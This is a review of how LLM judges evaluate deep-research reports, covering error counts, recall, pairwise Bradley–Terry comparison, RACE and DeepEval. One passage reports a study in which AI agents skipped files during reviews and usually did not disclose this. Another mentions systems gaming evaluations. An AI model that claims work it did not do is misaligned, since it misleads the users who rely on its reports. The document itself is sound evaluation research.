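With the ordinary prompt, Qwen found almost two thirds fewer errors when five documents were joined together, and DeepSeek found half as many. When the models checked one sentence at a time, both found only about 4% fewer errors in the joined documents.

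Qwen's ranking accuracy hardly changed with the ordinary prompt, even though it no longer listed most of the errors. A judge can miss many errors and still rank systems equally well if it misses them evenly across systems. The results for the further-trained GPT-4o are consistent with this, since it listed fewer errors in the shorter texts than the other methods did and still ranked the systems well. An incomplete list is enough for a developer who only wants to know which system is better, but not for one who wants to correct a report.

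It is less clear how well the sentence-by-sentence method would work for research reports, because Domhan and Zhu did not test errors that involve several parts of a document, such as inconsistencies. A translation error usually lies in one sentence, but two contradictory claims in a report may be 30 pages apart. For a report with 200 claims, the method would need only about 200 calls, each comparing one claim with the rest of the text, instead of 19,900 comparisons of pairs. But each contradiction would come up twice, once for each claim, and someone would have to remove the duplicates.

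These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may well produce longer lists, but incomplete reading remains a problem. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading AI agents on reviewing collections of code or text files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in these undisclosed cases as in runs where they opened every file. Asking a judge for quotations ensures that it has read the passages it quotes, but it may have skipped the rest.

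### Auditing claims one by one

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Chien-Sheng Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that other scores can miss serious errors. Its ClaimProbe audit splits a deep research report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures hallucination (claims without a basis in the evidence), misattribution (claims credited to the wrong source), the state of the citations, and the share of necessary facts the report includes. Strong systems left out key evidence and misattributed claims even when their scores on a rubric (a list of grading criteria) remained stable.

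Chien-Sheng Wu then took three existing research systems and replaced only the part that writes the report. The replacement, ClaimWriter, extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline, and drafts each section from claims linked to their sources. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the share of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at that would have seen little reason to switch.

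The size of these gains may not carry over to other audits, because ClaimWriter builds reports from the same units that ClaimProbe checks. The results also don't show that every checklist would have missed the problems. Measuring necessary facts requires a list of facts the report should contain, which is effectively a checklist.

Error counting is generally weak on omissions, because a judge cannot quote what isn't there. Translation annotators have the same problem, so *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tells them to mark a special word, "MISSING", when a translation leaves something out. Domhan and Zhu note that their sentence-by-sentence method cannot penalise the omission of a whole sentence, since the judge never has that sentence to mark. Translation annotators can at least find omissions by checking the original. A research report has no original, so a checklist is a better way to catch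 its foreseeable omissions.

### Raw counts and rates

Report A on electric vehicles has 3 contradictions in 4,000 words, and report B has 8 in 16,000. A is more consistent by raw count, and DeepEval's conversion table, which ignores length, gives A 80 and B 60. A developer who divides by length would rank B first, because A has 0.75 contradictions per 1,000 words and B has 0.5.

The MQM formula divides the penalty by length and puts B slightly ahead. If each contradiction counts as a major error, A scores 99.63 and B scores 99.75. The formula suits texts with many errors, such as one machine translation in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) that had a penalty of 27.9 points per 100 words and a score of 72.1. For reports with a few contradictions in thousands of words, a developer would have to calculate the penalty per 1,000 words or more to see much difference.

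Dividing by length is also safer in translation, because the original largely determines how long the translation will be. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* uses the word count of the source text, so a translator can't lower the penalty by writing more. But the writer of a research report chooses its length. Adding 4,000 words of harmless background to A would halve its rate to 0.375 and put it ahead of B, without fixing any of its three contradictions. Raw counts have the opposite fault of rewarding short, cautious reports.

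A raw count is right when each error does the same harm regardless of how much correct text surrounds it. A wrong dose in a medical review is just as dangerous if the other 50 pages are correct, and an editor fixing B must deal with eight contradictions however long B is. Raw counts also work well when all the reports have to be about the same length. A rate is right when a developer wants to compare how error-prone systems are and their reports differ in length. It also suits readers who consult one passage and want to know how likely it is to contain an error.

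Word count isn't always the best denominator. For missing citations, the natural choice is the number of claims that need one, because a report that is mostly explanation has fewer chances to omit a citation. A contradiction involves a pair of claims, and if B has four times as many claims as A, it has about 16 times as many pairs. A's rate of contradictions per pair is then six times B's. This exaggerates B's advantage, since the claims in most pairs are unrelated, but the rate per 1,000 words probably understates it.

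With so few errors, the difference could also be luck. Suppose contradictions occur independently and at the same rate per word in both reports. A makes up a fifth of the combined text, so each of the 11 contradictions has a one in five chance of being in A. The probability that A contains three or more is then about 38%. One report from each system is far too little to show that B's author is more careful, and a developer who wants to compare systems by error rate needs many reports from each.

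### The errors that the judge misses

All of this assumes that the judge's list is correct. For a list of errors, precision is the share of entries that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that the judge listed. If a report contains E errors, the length of the list is

number listed = E × recall / precision

The count is therefore right whenever precision and recall are equal, even when both are low. If both are 50% and report B contains eight contradictions, the judge lists eight, but four of those are false alarms and it misses four real ones. The score is correct, but an editor who works through the list wastes half the effort and leaves half the contradictions in the report.

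Precision is easy to check. A person reads each listed error and decides whether it is real, which takes minutes for a short list. But this doesn't reveal the errors the judge missed. Suppose the judge finds all three contradictions in A and only four of the eight in B, with no false alarms. The person confirms all seven, and the judge appears to be perfect, yet B's rate appears to be 0.25 contradictions per 1,000 words instead of 0.5. The results on longer texts suggest that this is a realistic danger, since a judge whose recall falls with length will make long reports look more accurate than they are.

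Measuring recall requires someone to check text that the judge did not flag. For errors that lie in a single sentence, a person can check a random sample of the unflagged sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses random samples of about 200 sentences per part to estimate how often each part of a research system makes mistakes. If 20% of such a sample is faulty, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But sampling single sentences doesn't work for contradictions, because the sentence that conflicts with a sampled one will usually be outside the sample.

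Two judges working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many errors a document contains. If one finds five real errors, the other finds four, and two are on both lists, then the second judge has found two fifths of the first judge's errors. If it has also found two fifths of all the errors, its four errors imply a total of ten. The true number is probably higher, because both judges are likely to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

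Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working without assistance, the specialists labelled only 60.8% correctly. Some of a judge's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the human reviewer missed. Huang and colleagues propose keeping the reference labels open to revision. When a fact-checking system disagrees with a label, it submits evidence, and an auditor settles the dispute.

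Planting errors avoids that problem, because the person who planted them knows where they are. *HalluPeer* (2026) does this with scientific peer reviews. It first checks that a sentence can hold a particular kind of false statement, then a model rewrites the sentence to include it and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer could do the same with contradictions, by changing a growth rate in one chapter and checking whether the judge flags the inconsistency. If the judge finds 12 of 20 planted contradictions, its estimated recall is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 points. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The test should also use reports as long as those the judge will grade, since a judge that finds every planted error in 500 words may miss many in 16,000.

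## The case for comparing documents side by side

The reader who read both electric vehicle reports found A's analysis deeper, which neither a checklist nor a list of errors would have shown. Someone who has read both reports can often say which one goes deeper, even though nobody can say how deep an analysis must be to deserve 70 out of 100. Supporters of pairwise comparison think the same is true of insight and style.

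Comparing reports also doesn't require a stable scale. A judge that rates reports one at a time has to mean the same thing by a 7 on the first report and the three-hundredth. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, prefer comparisons because they are less affected when a judge's use of the scale drifts and better at separating systems of similar quality. *DeepResearch Bench* reports a related problem from early experiments, in which judges that scored reports in isolation gave nearly all of them high marks.

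Pairwise choices are not always stable either. Ding and colleagues compared two question-answering systems on 15 questions and repeated the whole procedure three times. On conciseness, their own system won 14% of the decided comparisons in one run and 62% in another. The systems wrote new answers each time, which may explain some of the difference, but a developer who stopped after one run could have concluded that either system was more concise.

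### From taste tests to chatbots

Statisticians have studied paired comparisons for about a century. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, traces the two standard models to Thurstone in 1927 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, though Zermelo had independently proposed the second in 1929. Researchers have since used them to compare soft drinks, unpleasant sounds and scientific journals. Paired comparison appealed to researchers then for much the same reason it does now, which is that a person who gives two drinks the same rating may still prefer one when tasting them together.

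Two projects from 2023 made the method popular for language models. MT-Bench collected expert judgments on pairs of answers in multi-turn conversations, and Chatbot Arena let website visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), Chatbot Arena's organisers found Elo ratings, a system from chess, too sensitive to the order of the votes and used the Bradley–Terry model instead. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) also applies Bradley–Terry, to people's votes on research reports.

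### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each document a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The odds that A beats B are e^(a − b) to 1, so only the difference between their strengths matters. Suppose we add a third report on electric vehicles, C, and the strengths of A, B and C for depth are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Then e^a, e^b and e^c are about 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1), also 67%, and A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

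Evaluators work in the other direction, from results to strengths. They look for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If 15 people compare each pair, and A beats B ten times, B beats C ten times and A beats C twelve times, the strengths above fit perfectly. If A beats C only nine times, no set of strengths fits all three results. The best compromise is about 0.73, 0.37 and 0:

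| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 59% |
| B beats C | 67% | 59% |
| A beats C | 60% | 68% |

The model needs enough comparisons to estimate each report's strength. If a report wins every comparison, its estimated strength is infinite, which is quite possible when each report has only a few opponents. Cattelan describes corrections that keep the estimate finite.

Papers often report strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific peer reviews and rates it at 1,272 points for how well its reviews are grounded, compared with 1,118 for its nearest rival. That 154-point lead implies that the system would win about 71% of direct comparisons with the rival.

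### Ties and strong preferences

The original model allows only wins and losses, so evaluators have to decide how to count ties. DeepEval leaves them out of its win rate, and so does *ReportLogic* (2026), which compares reports on their logical quality. This can exaggerate small differences. A system with 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 ties has a win rate of 75%. *ProReviewer* counts a tie as half a win for each side, which would give the same system 51%.

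A better-founded solution is to make the tie an outcome in its own right. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) builds on an extension of this kind that Davidson published in 1970. The ordinal version of Bradley–Terry goes further and also keeps the strength of each preference. The judge picks one of five levels, from "A is much worse" to "A is much better", and four thresholds t separate the levels:

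P(verdict at level h or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t_h − (a − b)))

The thresholds are symmetrical, so that swapping A and B simply reverses the verdicts. Take the strengths from the first example, with a − b = 0.69, and suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5:

| Verdict on A | Probability | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 10% | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 13% | 25 |
| Tie | 22% | 50 |
| Slightly better | 24% | 75 |
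| Much better | 31% | 100 |

A's expected score against B is about 63 points. Wu and colleagues use this model in CompareDR, where a report's comparative score is its expected score against the other reports on the same task.

The choice of model may matter little for the ranking. Cattelan analysed the preferences of 303 students among six universities, and handled "no preference" answers in two ways, first splitting them evenly between the two universities and then giving them a category of their own. The order of the universities did not change, and the largest change in any estimated strength was from 0.982 to 0.998.

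Strength of preference is useful when systems are close in quality. In simulations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a statistical test that used the size of each win needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference, while a test that counted only who won needed 1,143. But some judges handle extra levels badly. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences. It chose correctly 74.2% of the time with two options, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% with five levels. A developer considering the ordinal model should first check that the judge can handle the extra levels.

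### When preferences form a circle

A judge may prefer report A to report B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and any ranking of the three reports will contradict at least one of them.

Even a careful judge can have circular preferences. Suppose three reports rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on depth, B, C, A on sources, and C, A, B on clarity. A judge that always prefers the report that is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking about one quality at a time should help, although depth itself has several parts, so the same problem could arise there.

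*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when it compares answers to everyday instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of the instructions when the three systems differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had circular preferences on 21–23%, regardless of how close the systems were. Position bias explained some of the circles, but others remained even where reversing the order of the answers did not change the verdicts.

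Both judges date from 2023, and current ones are probably more consistent. The effect of similar quality still matters, because developers most need a judge's help when the leading systems are close. Changing the prompt did little to help. A checklist reduced the circles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025), a later paper on the problem, cleans the judge's training data instead.

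Circular preferences affect rankings of systems less than rankings of single documents. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no circles among 20 systems. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the systems being judged, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

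The Bradley–Terry model produces a ranking even when the judge's preferences form a cycle, which can hide the cycle. If report A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. A reader who saw only the strengths would think the judge could not tell the reports apart.

### All pairs, one baseline or a reference report

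Evaluators also have to decide which documents the judge compares. In the all-pairs design, the judge compares every report with every other report on the same task. This gives direct evidence about any two systems, and no single opponent can distort the ranking. However, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems.

The design that needs fewer comparisons compares every system with one fixed baseline, as the chatbot benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do. It separates systems well only if the baseline is close to them in quality. With the strengths from the first example, A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, so using C as the baseline leaves a gap of 13 points between A and B. If C were much worse, with an e^c of 0.1 instead of 1, A would win 98% of the time and B 95%, a much smaller gap even though A and B differ in strength as much as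 before.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with 22 systems on 750 prompts, using each system in turn as the baseline and comparing the resulting rankings with the one from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Kendall's τ was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a system of middling quality, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons did not help rank the others.

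A prompt helps to separate two systems only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. This happened in 45% of comparisons with o3 as the baseline and 61% with the best choice, o3 Mini. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one system wins 55% of the prompts on which the two differ, an evaluator would need 1,372 prompts with o3 or 1,012 with o3 Mini. Research benchmarks are far smaller. LiveResearchBench and DeepResearch Bench have 100 tasks each, slightly fewer than the 110 needed to detect even a 65% to 35% split with o3 Mini.

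Rankings can also depend on the choice of baseline when a judge's preferences are intransitive, meaning it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems kept the same rank across all baselines. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised Kendall's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, after adjusting for answer length.

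*DeepResearch Bench* uses a third design, called RACE, in which the judge scores each report relative to a reference report:

1. From the task, the judge model sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, averaged over several attempts.
2. It writes specific criteria for each of these qualities, also with weights.
3. It reads the new report and the reference together and scores both on every criterion.
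4. A program combines the scores into one weighted total for each report, T for the new one and R for the reference.

The final score is

score = 100 × T / (T + R)

If the new report gets 6 and the reference 8, the score is 42.9, and a report that equals the reference gets 50. The formula has the same shape as Bradley–Terry's, but a score of 42.9 does not mean that people would prefer the new report 42.9% of the time. The benchmark's creators advise readers to look at ranks and proportional differences, not the absolute scores.

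RACE measures how much better or worse a report is than the reference, so it can separate two reports that both beat the reference, which a plain win or loss cannot do. The reference also seems to help the judge. On 50 Chinese tasks, RACE agreed with human preferences on 71.3% of report pairs, compared with 66.6% without the reference. But the judge never sees two competing reports together. It also writes its criteria from the task alone, so an unexpected insight earns credit only if one of those criteria covers it.

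The reference reports came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research in April 2025, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's system came first with 48.9, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0, and resembling the references may have helped it. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still uses RACE, with GPT-5.5 as judge. If the references still date from 2025, they may be weak compared with newer reports, although this should affect graded scores less than counts of wins.

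### Does comparing make a judge more accurate?

Wang and colleagues tested four judges on two collections of chatbot answers, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judge either rated each answer alone from 1 to 9 or chose between two answers. The table shows the best accuracy for each method, with or without written reasoning, when the researchers used the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict:

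| Judge | RewardBench, rating | RewardBench, choosing | MT-Bench, rating | MT-Bench, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

Only the strongest judge did better when choosing between two answers than when scoring each one separately. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing is harder because the judge has to use both texts at once. The small judges recovered much of the lost accuracy on RewardBench when they scored both answers as part of the comparison.

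Even GPT-4o's gain from comparing answers depended partly on how coarse its ratings were. With written verdicts and no reasoning, choosing the better answer beat rating each one by 5.7 points on RewardBench, because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same rating. Using the model's probabilities instead of its written verdicts broke most of these ties and cut the gap to 2.5 points. Finer scores would therefore provide part of the benefit of comparison.

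Probabilities also help when swapping the order of the documents changes the judge's verdict. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 65% still favours A. With ties allowed, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

Another proposal, PRePair, tries to combine the two ways of judging. The judge first analyses each text alone, then reads both analyses and chooses between the texts. Analysing the texts separately is meant to make the analysis harder to bias, while the final step keeps the benefit of comparison. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 protocols, including PRePair, with 25 open models on four collections of human preferences. PRePair had the highest average accuracy, 67.9%, compared with 66.2% when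 the judge was simply asked which text was better.

The gain came mostly from one collection of deliberately misleading examples, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On a collection of summaries, it fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. PRePair helped weak judges most. When Liu and colleagues paired each protocol with the judge that suited it best, PRePair ranked only seventh, with 85.8% against 84.8% for the simple prompt. Several elaborate protocols, including one in which the judge listed detailed differences between the texts before choosing, did worse on average than the simple prompt.

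All 15 protocols ended in a choice between two texts, so the experiment shows how to run a comparison but not whether to use one instead of a checklist or a list of errors. The texts were also short, averaging 57 to 192 words depending on the collection. If a small judge model already has trouble comparing texts of that length, a much better one could have trouble comparing two 10,000-word reports.

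### Better, but good enough?

A preference does not establish whether either document is good enough. Both may be shallow even if the judge finds A deeper than B, and A still fails two of the eight requirements of its task. Wu and colleagues make this objection even though their own method relies partly on comparisons.

A Bradley–Terry model also cannot set a level above which a report is acceptable, because adding 5 to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes everything and the other likes nothing. Results from separate studies cannot be compared unless the studies share at least one document. A system that wins 60% of its comparisons in January and 60% in June, against different opponents, may have improved a lot or become worse.

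Supporters can reply that many decisions need only a preference. A developer choosing between two versions of a system will release one anyway, and style may have no meaningful minimum standard. A hospital that commissions a medical review needs more than a preference, because it may have to reject every candidate.

One remedy is to include a report that experts have already judged barely acceptable. Any report that reliably beats it on depth is then probably deep enough. This requires people to make the absolute judgment separately for each task. RACE's references do not serve this purpose because a machine wrote them, so equalling one shows only that a report is as good as that machine's work.

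## The case for choosing the protocol criterion by criterion

The ranking of the two electric vehicle reports depends on the protocol. B leads 100 to 75 on the checklist, but A does better on a count of contradictions and a comparison on depth. Each protocol measures a different quality, so a developer who used only one would miss the others.

Wang and colleagues designed DeepEval, the judging suite of LiveResearchBench, around this problem. They argue that criteria differ in granularity, so "no single evaluation protocol is sufficient", and they choose a protocol for each of six criteria. They class two of the criteria as report-level and four as content-level:

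| Criterion | Group | Protocol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Report | Checklist | Share of 10 fixed items passed |
| Consistency | Report | Error counting | Score from the number of contradictions |
| Coverage | Content | Checklist | Share of the task's requirements met |
| Depth of analysis | Content | Pairwise comparison | Win rate against one baseline system |
| Citation association | Content | Error counting | Score from the number of uncited claims |
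| Citation accuracy | Content | Tree of checks | Number of bad links and unsupported claims |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each report separately, and DeepEval averages their scores.

### Checklists for presentation and coverage

The presentation checklist is the same for every task. Wang and colleagues based it on common faults in a pilot study. In shortened form, its items are:

1. The structure is clear and logical, and addresses the question.
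2. There are no grammar or spelling errors.
3. Every entry in the reference list has a citation in the text.
4. Every citation in the text has an entry in the reference list.
5. There is exactly one reference list, in a consistent order.
6. The citation style is the same throughout.
7. Citations stand at the end of a clause or sentence.
8. Any figures and tables are complete.
9. Headings, tables and other formatting are correct and consistent.
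10. Numbered citations have no gaps or duplicates.

The judge has to ignore whether the content is correct and fail an item for any fault. Six of the ten items concern citations and references, and only the first concerns organisation, so a badly organised report with tidy references could still score 90. Most systems did well on structure and differed on the mechanics. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, for example, kept to one citation style in only 31%, 32% and 24% of their reports.

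Changing the checklist can change the ranking. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* combined DeepEval's items with those of two other suites into ten new yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research passed 96–98% of them, depending on the collection of tasks, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research passed 90–91%. On DeepEval's list, Sonar is ahead by 83.5 to 74.3. The tasks also differed, so the items may not explain the whole reversal, but a presentation score means little unless readers know which checklist produced it.

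Coverage items come from the task. GPT-5 drafts them, and human experts check them in several rounds. The experts' guidelines use the electric vehicle query as an example. An item on whether the report mentions Tesla by name is valid but unnecessary, since a broader item covers all four makers. An item requiring the report to cover every electric vehicle company on the market is unacceptable, because nobody could verify it. The dataset that Wang and colleagues released has 543 items for 80 questions, or about seven per question.

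The coverage prompt also gives a report no credit for describing how someone could find the data or for stating that the data are unavailable. Denying credit for describing a search prevents a system from passing with a research plan. Denying credit for stating that data are unavailable is harder to defend. A report that admits it found no figure for BYD's production capacity scores the same as one that ignores the subject, but a judge without web access would probably accept an invented figure.

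### Error counts for consistency and citations

For consistency, the judge lists as many substantive contradictions as it can find, leaving out minor quibbles. Factual accuracy doesn't count here, so a report that gives the same wrong growth rate in every chapter can get full marks. The full conversion table is:

| Errors | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 13–14 | 15–17 | 18 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
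| Score | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

One more contradiction would leave report A at 80 but lower report B from 60 to 50. All contradictions count equally, whether they concern the size of the whole market or the launch date of one car, although Wang and colleagues note that users can change the penalties.

Averaging the two judges' scores can hide errors they found. Suppose each judge finds four of B's eight contradictions, with no overlap. Together they have found all eight, but each scores B at 80, so the average is also 80. Merging their lists and removing duplicates before scoring would give the correct 60.

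Citation association uses the same procedure and table. The judge lists factual claims that need a citation but lack one, and citations that obviously don't match their claims, such as a healthcare page cited for the market share of rockets. A link at the end of a paragraph can cover the claims before it.

The table suits this criterion less well, because it ignores how many claims a report makes. It describes 11 or 12 uncited claims as "Most claims lack citations", but 12 is only 6% of the claims in a 200-claim report. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which writes long reports, scored 30.9, roughly what a report with 13 or 14 uncited claims would get. An editor would have a lot of gaps to fill, but the score doesn't show what share of the system's claims lack citations.

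### Five scales behind the depth comparison

For depth, the judge reads two reports and gives each a score from 0 to 5 on five scales:

- How far it breaks ideas down into specific causes and mechanisms.
- Whether it explores implications and trade-offs.
- How critically it examines assumptions and alternatives.
- Whether its evidence advances the argument.
- How much substantive analysis it contains for its length.

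The report with the higher total wins, unless the totals are within one point of each other, in which case they tie. The judge has to ignore coverage, correctness, presentation and citations. DeepEval runs the judge on each pair in both orders and averages the totals. If A gets 18 points and B gets 14 in one order, and they get 17 and 15 in the other, the averages are 17.5 and 14.5, and A wins.

This is closer to joint scoring than to a simple preference. Each scale has written descriptions for 0, 3 and 5, so the judge makes anchored ratings, the method that Wang and colleagues rejected for every criterion. Here, though, the judge rates five narrower qualities instead of one broad one, and it sees a second report while doing so. Wang and colleagues don't test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much the comparison itself contributes.

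DeepEval compares every system with one baseline, Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5. The table lists seven of the 17 systems, with their win rates from Wang and colleagues' website and their coverage scores. The baseline's coverage score is 65.3.

| System | Coverage | Depth, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deerflow+ | 61.6 | 63.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 75.8 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.4 | 28.4% |
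| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 85.0 | 13.3% |
| Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research | 89.3 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 0.5% |
| Manus | 73.3 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems are good at collecting information and poor at analysing it. Grok-4 Heavy supports this, with the best coverage but a win rate of only 6.1% for depth. (Wang and colleagues write that it "barely outperforms" the baseline on depth, which that win rate contradicts.) These results are a good reason to score coverage and depth separately. They are a weaker reason to use a different protocol for each, because the protocols themselves could account for some of the gap between the two rankings. For example, a checklist item on electric vehicles checks only whether something is present, while the fifth depth scale penalises padding.

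Only two systems beat the baseline, and seven won 2% or less of their decided comparisons. The baseline was too strong to separate those seven, a problem that Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found with o3 as a baseline. The margins of loss would probably separate them, since a system that loses by 3 points out of 25 is closer to the baseline than one that loses by 12. Reducing each pair of totals to a win or a loss discards the margin, but the average margin would be easy to report as well.

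### A tree of checks for citation accuracy

For citation accuracy, DeepEval's judge has web access and works through a series of checks that Wang and colleagues call a rubric tree:

1. It groups all claims that cite the same link, which saves fetching a page more than once.
2. It checks whether the link works. If not, it records one error and stops.
3. It reads the start of the page to see whether the topic is relevant. If not, it records one error and stops.
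4. It checks each claim in the group against the page, and records one error for every claim that the page doesn't support.

Wang and colleagues used this only on three leading systems and two types of task. In slides for a conference talk, they give a human agreement rate of 87.1%. The average numbers of errors per market analysis were:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Grok-4 Deep Research | Open Deep Research |
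|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links | 11.1 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Irrelevant links | 10.1 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Unsupported claims | 43.8 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Total | 65.0 | 74.2 | 91.9 |

The total combines errors counted per cited page with errors counted per claim. If five claims about BYD cite the same page, the report gets one error when the page doesn't exist, but five when the page is real and relevant but supports none of them. A system that invents links could therefore have a lower total than one that misreads real sources, so a developer should look at the three kinds of error separately.

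Open Deep Research scored higher than GPT-5 on citation association (77.2 against 69.0) but made more citation errors in total. This may be because it cites more sources, which would leave fewer claims uncited but create more chances to cite a source wrongly. Wang and colleagues do not divide the error totals by the number of citations, so we can't tell whether this is the reason.

### From separate scores to one ranking

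Wang and colleagues argue that their six criteria stop systems from gaming the evaluation with shorter or safer reports. For example, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning wrote fairly concise reports, which had the second-best consistency score (73.0) but the worst coverage score (40.7). But this benefit comes from having several criteria, so a suite that used one protocol for all of them could have it too.

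Using several protocols makes the scores harder to combine. The LiveResearchBench ranking averages presentation, consistency, coverage and citation association, and leaves out depth and citation accuracy. The average gives a point lost for contradictions the same weight as a point lost for missing requirements, even though how much is deducted for each depends on the conversion table. Under that table, Open Deep Research comes first with 73.7, followed by GPT-5 with 73.1, Deerflow+ with 72.9 and Grok-4 Heavy with 72.3.

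If a developer halved the penalties for contradictions and uncited claims, so that every two errors deducted 5 points instead of 10, the averages recalculated from the published scores would put Grok-4 Heavy first with 81.8, ahead of GPT-5 with 80.9 and Open Deep Research with 80.1. Neither penalty is more correct, so the order of the leading systems depends on an arbitrary choice, and the separate scores are more informative than the average.

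### Why DeepEval has no overall ratings

Wang and colleagues dropped single ratings because those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. The judges gave vague reasons, such as that the report was well written overall. Once a judge had judged a report favorably, it rarely examined the details, so it missed errors and gave inflated scores.

Wang and colleagues don't define agreement, so it's unclear how bad this result is. If agreement meant giving exactly the same score on a scale from 0 to 10, nearly 60% would be respectable, because two people choosing at random would match only 9% of the time. If the judges only had to put two reports in the right order, 60% would be close to guessing.

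Research on essays supports the explanation, at least for some judges. When a general impression influences the scores for separate qualities, psychologists call it a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 LLM judges as the correlation between their scores for different qualities after adjusting for the essays' overall level. The correlation averaged 0.26 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, so a developer could reduce the problem by choosing a different judge. Trained human raters showed almost no halo effect on one set of essays (0.00–0.07) and about as much as the average LLM judge on another.

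The reliability of ratings also depends on what is being rated. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how consistently panels of LLM judges scored on a scale from 0 to 5. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for how similar two sentences were and 0.96 for how toxic a statement was, but only 0.57 for the quality of summaries. Human panels reached 0.93 on the same summaries. These results support choosing a protocol for each criterion, but they also suggest that Wang and colleagues went too far in rejecting ratings for all criteria. Their judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may rate whole reports better.

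### What the human study counted

Wang and colleagues report high agreement with human experts on every criterion, but the figures count different things:

| Criterion | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 98.3% of 300 items | The expert preferred the verdict of GPT-5 or Gemini |
| Coverage | 100% of 72 items | The expert preferred the verdict of GPT-5 or Gemini |
| Depth, judges unanimous | 95% of 40 pairs | The expert reached the same verdict |
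| Depth, judges divided | 92.5% of 40 pairs | The expert preferred the verdict of GPT-5 or Gemini |
| Consistency | 82% of 128 listed errors | The expert agreed with the judges |
| Citation association | 85.9% of 128 listed errors | The expert agreed with the judges |

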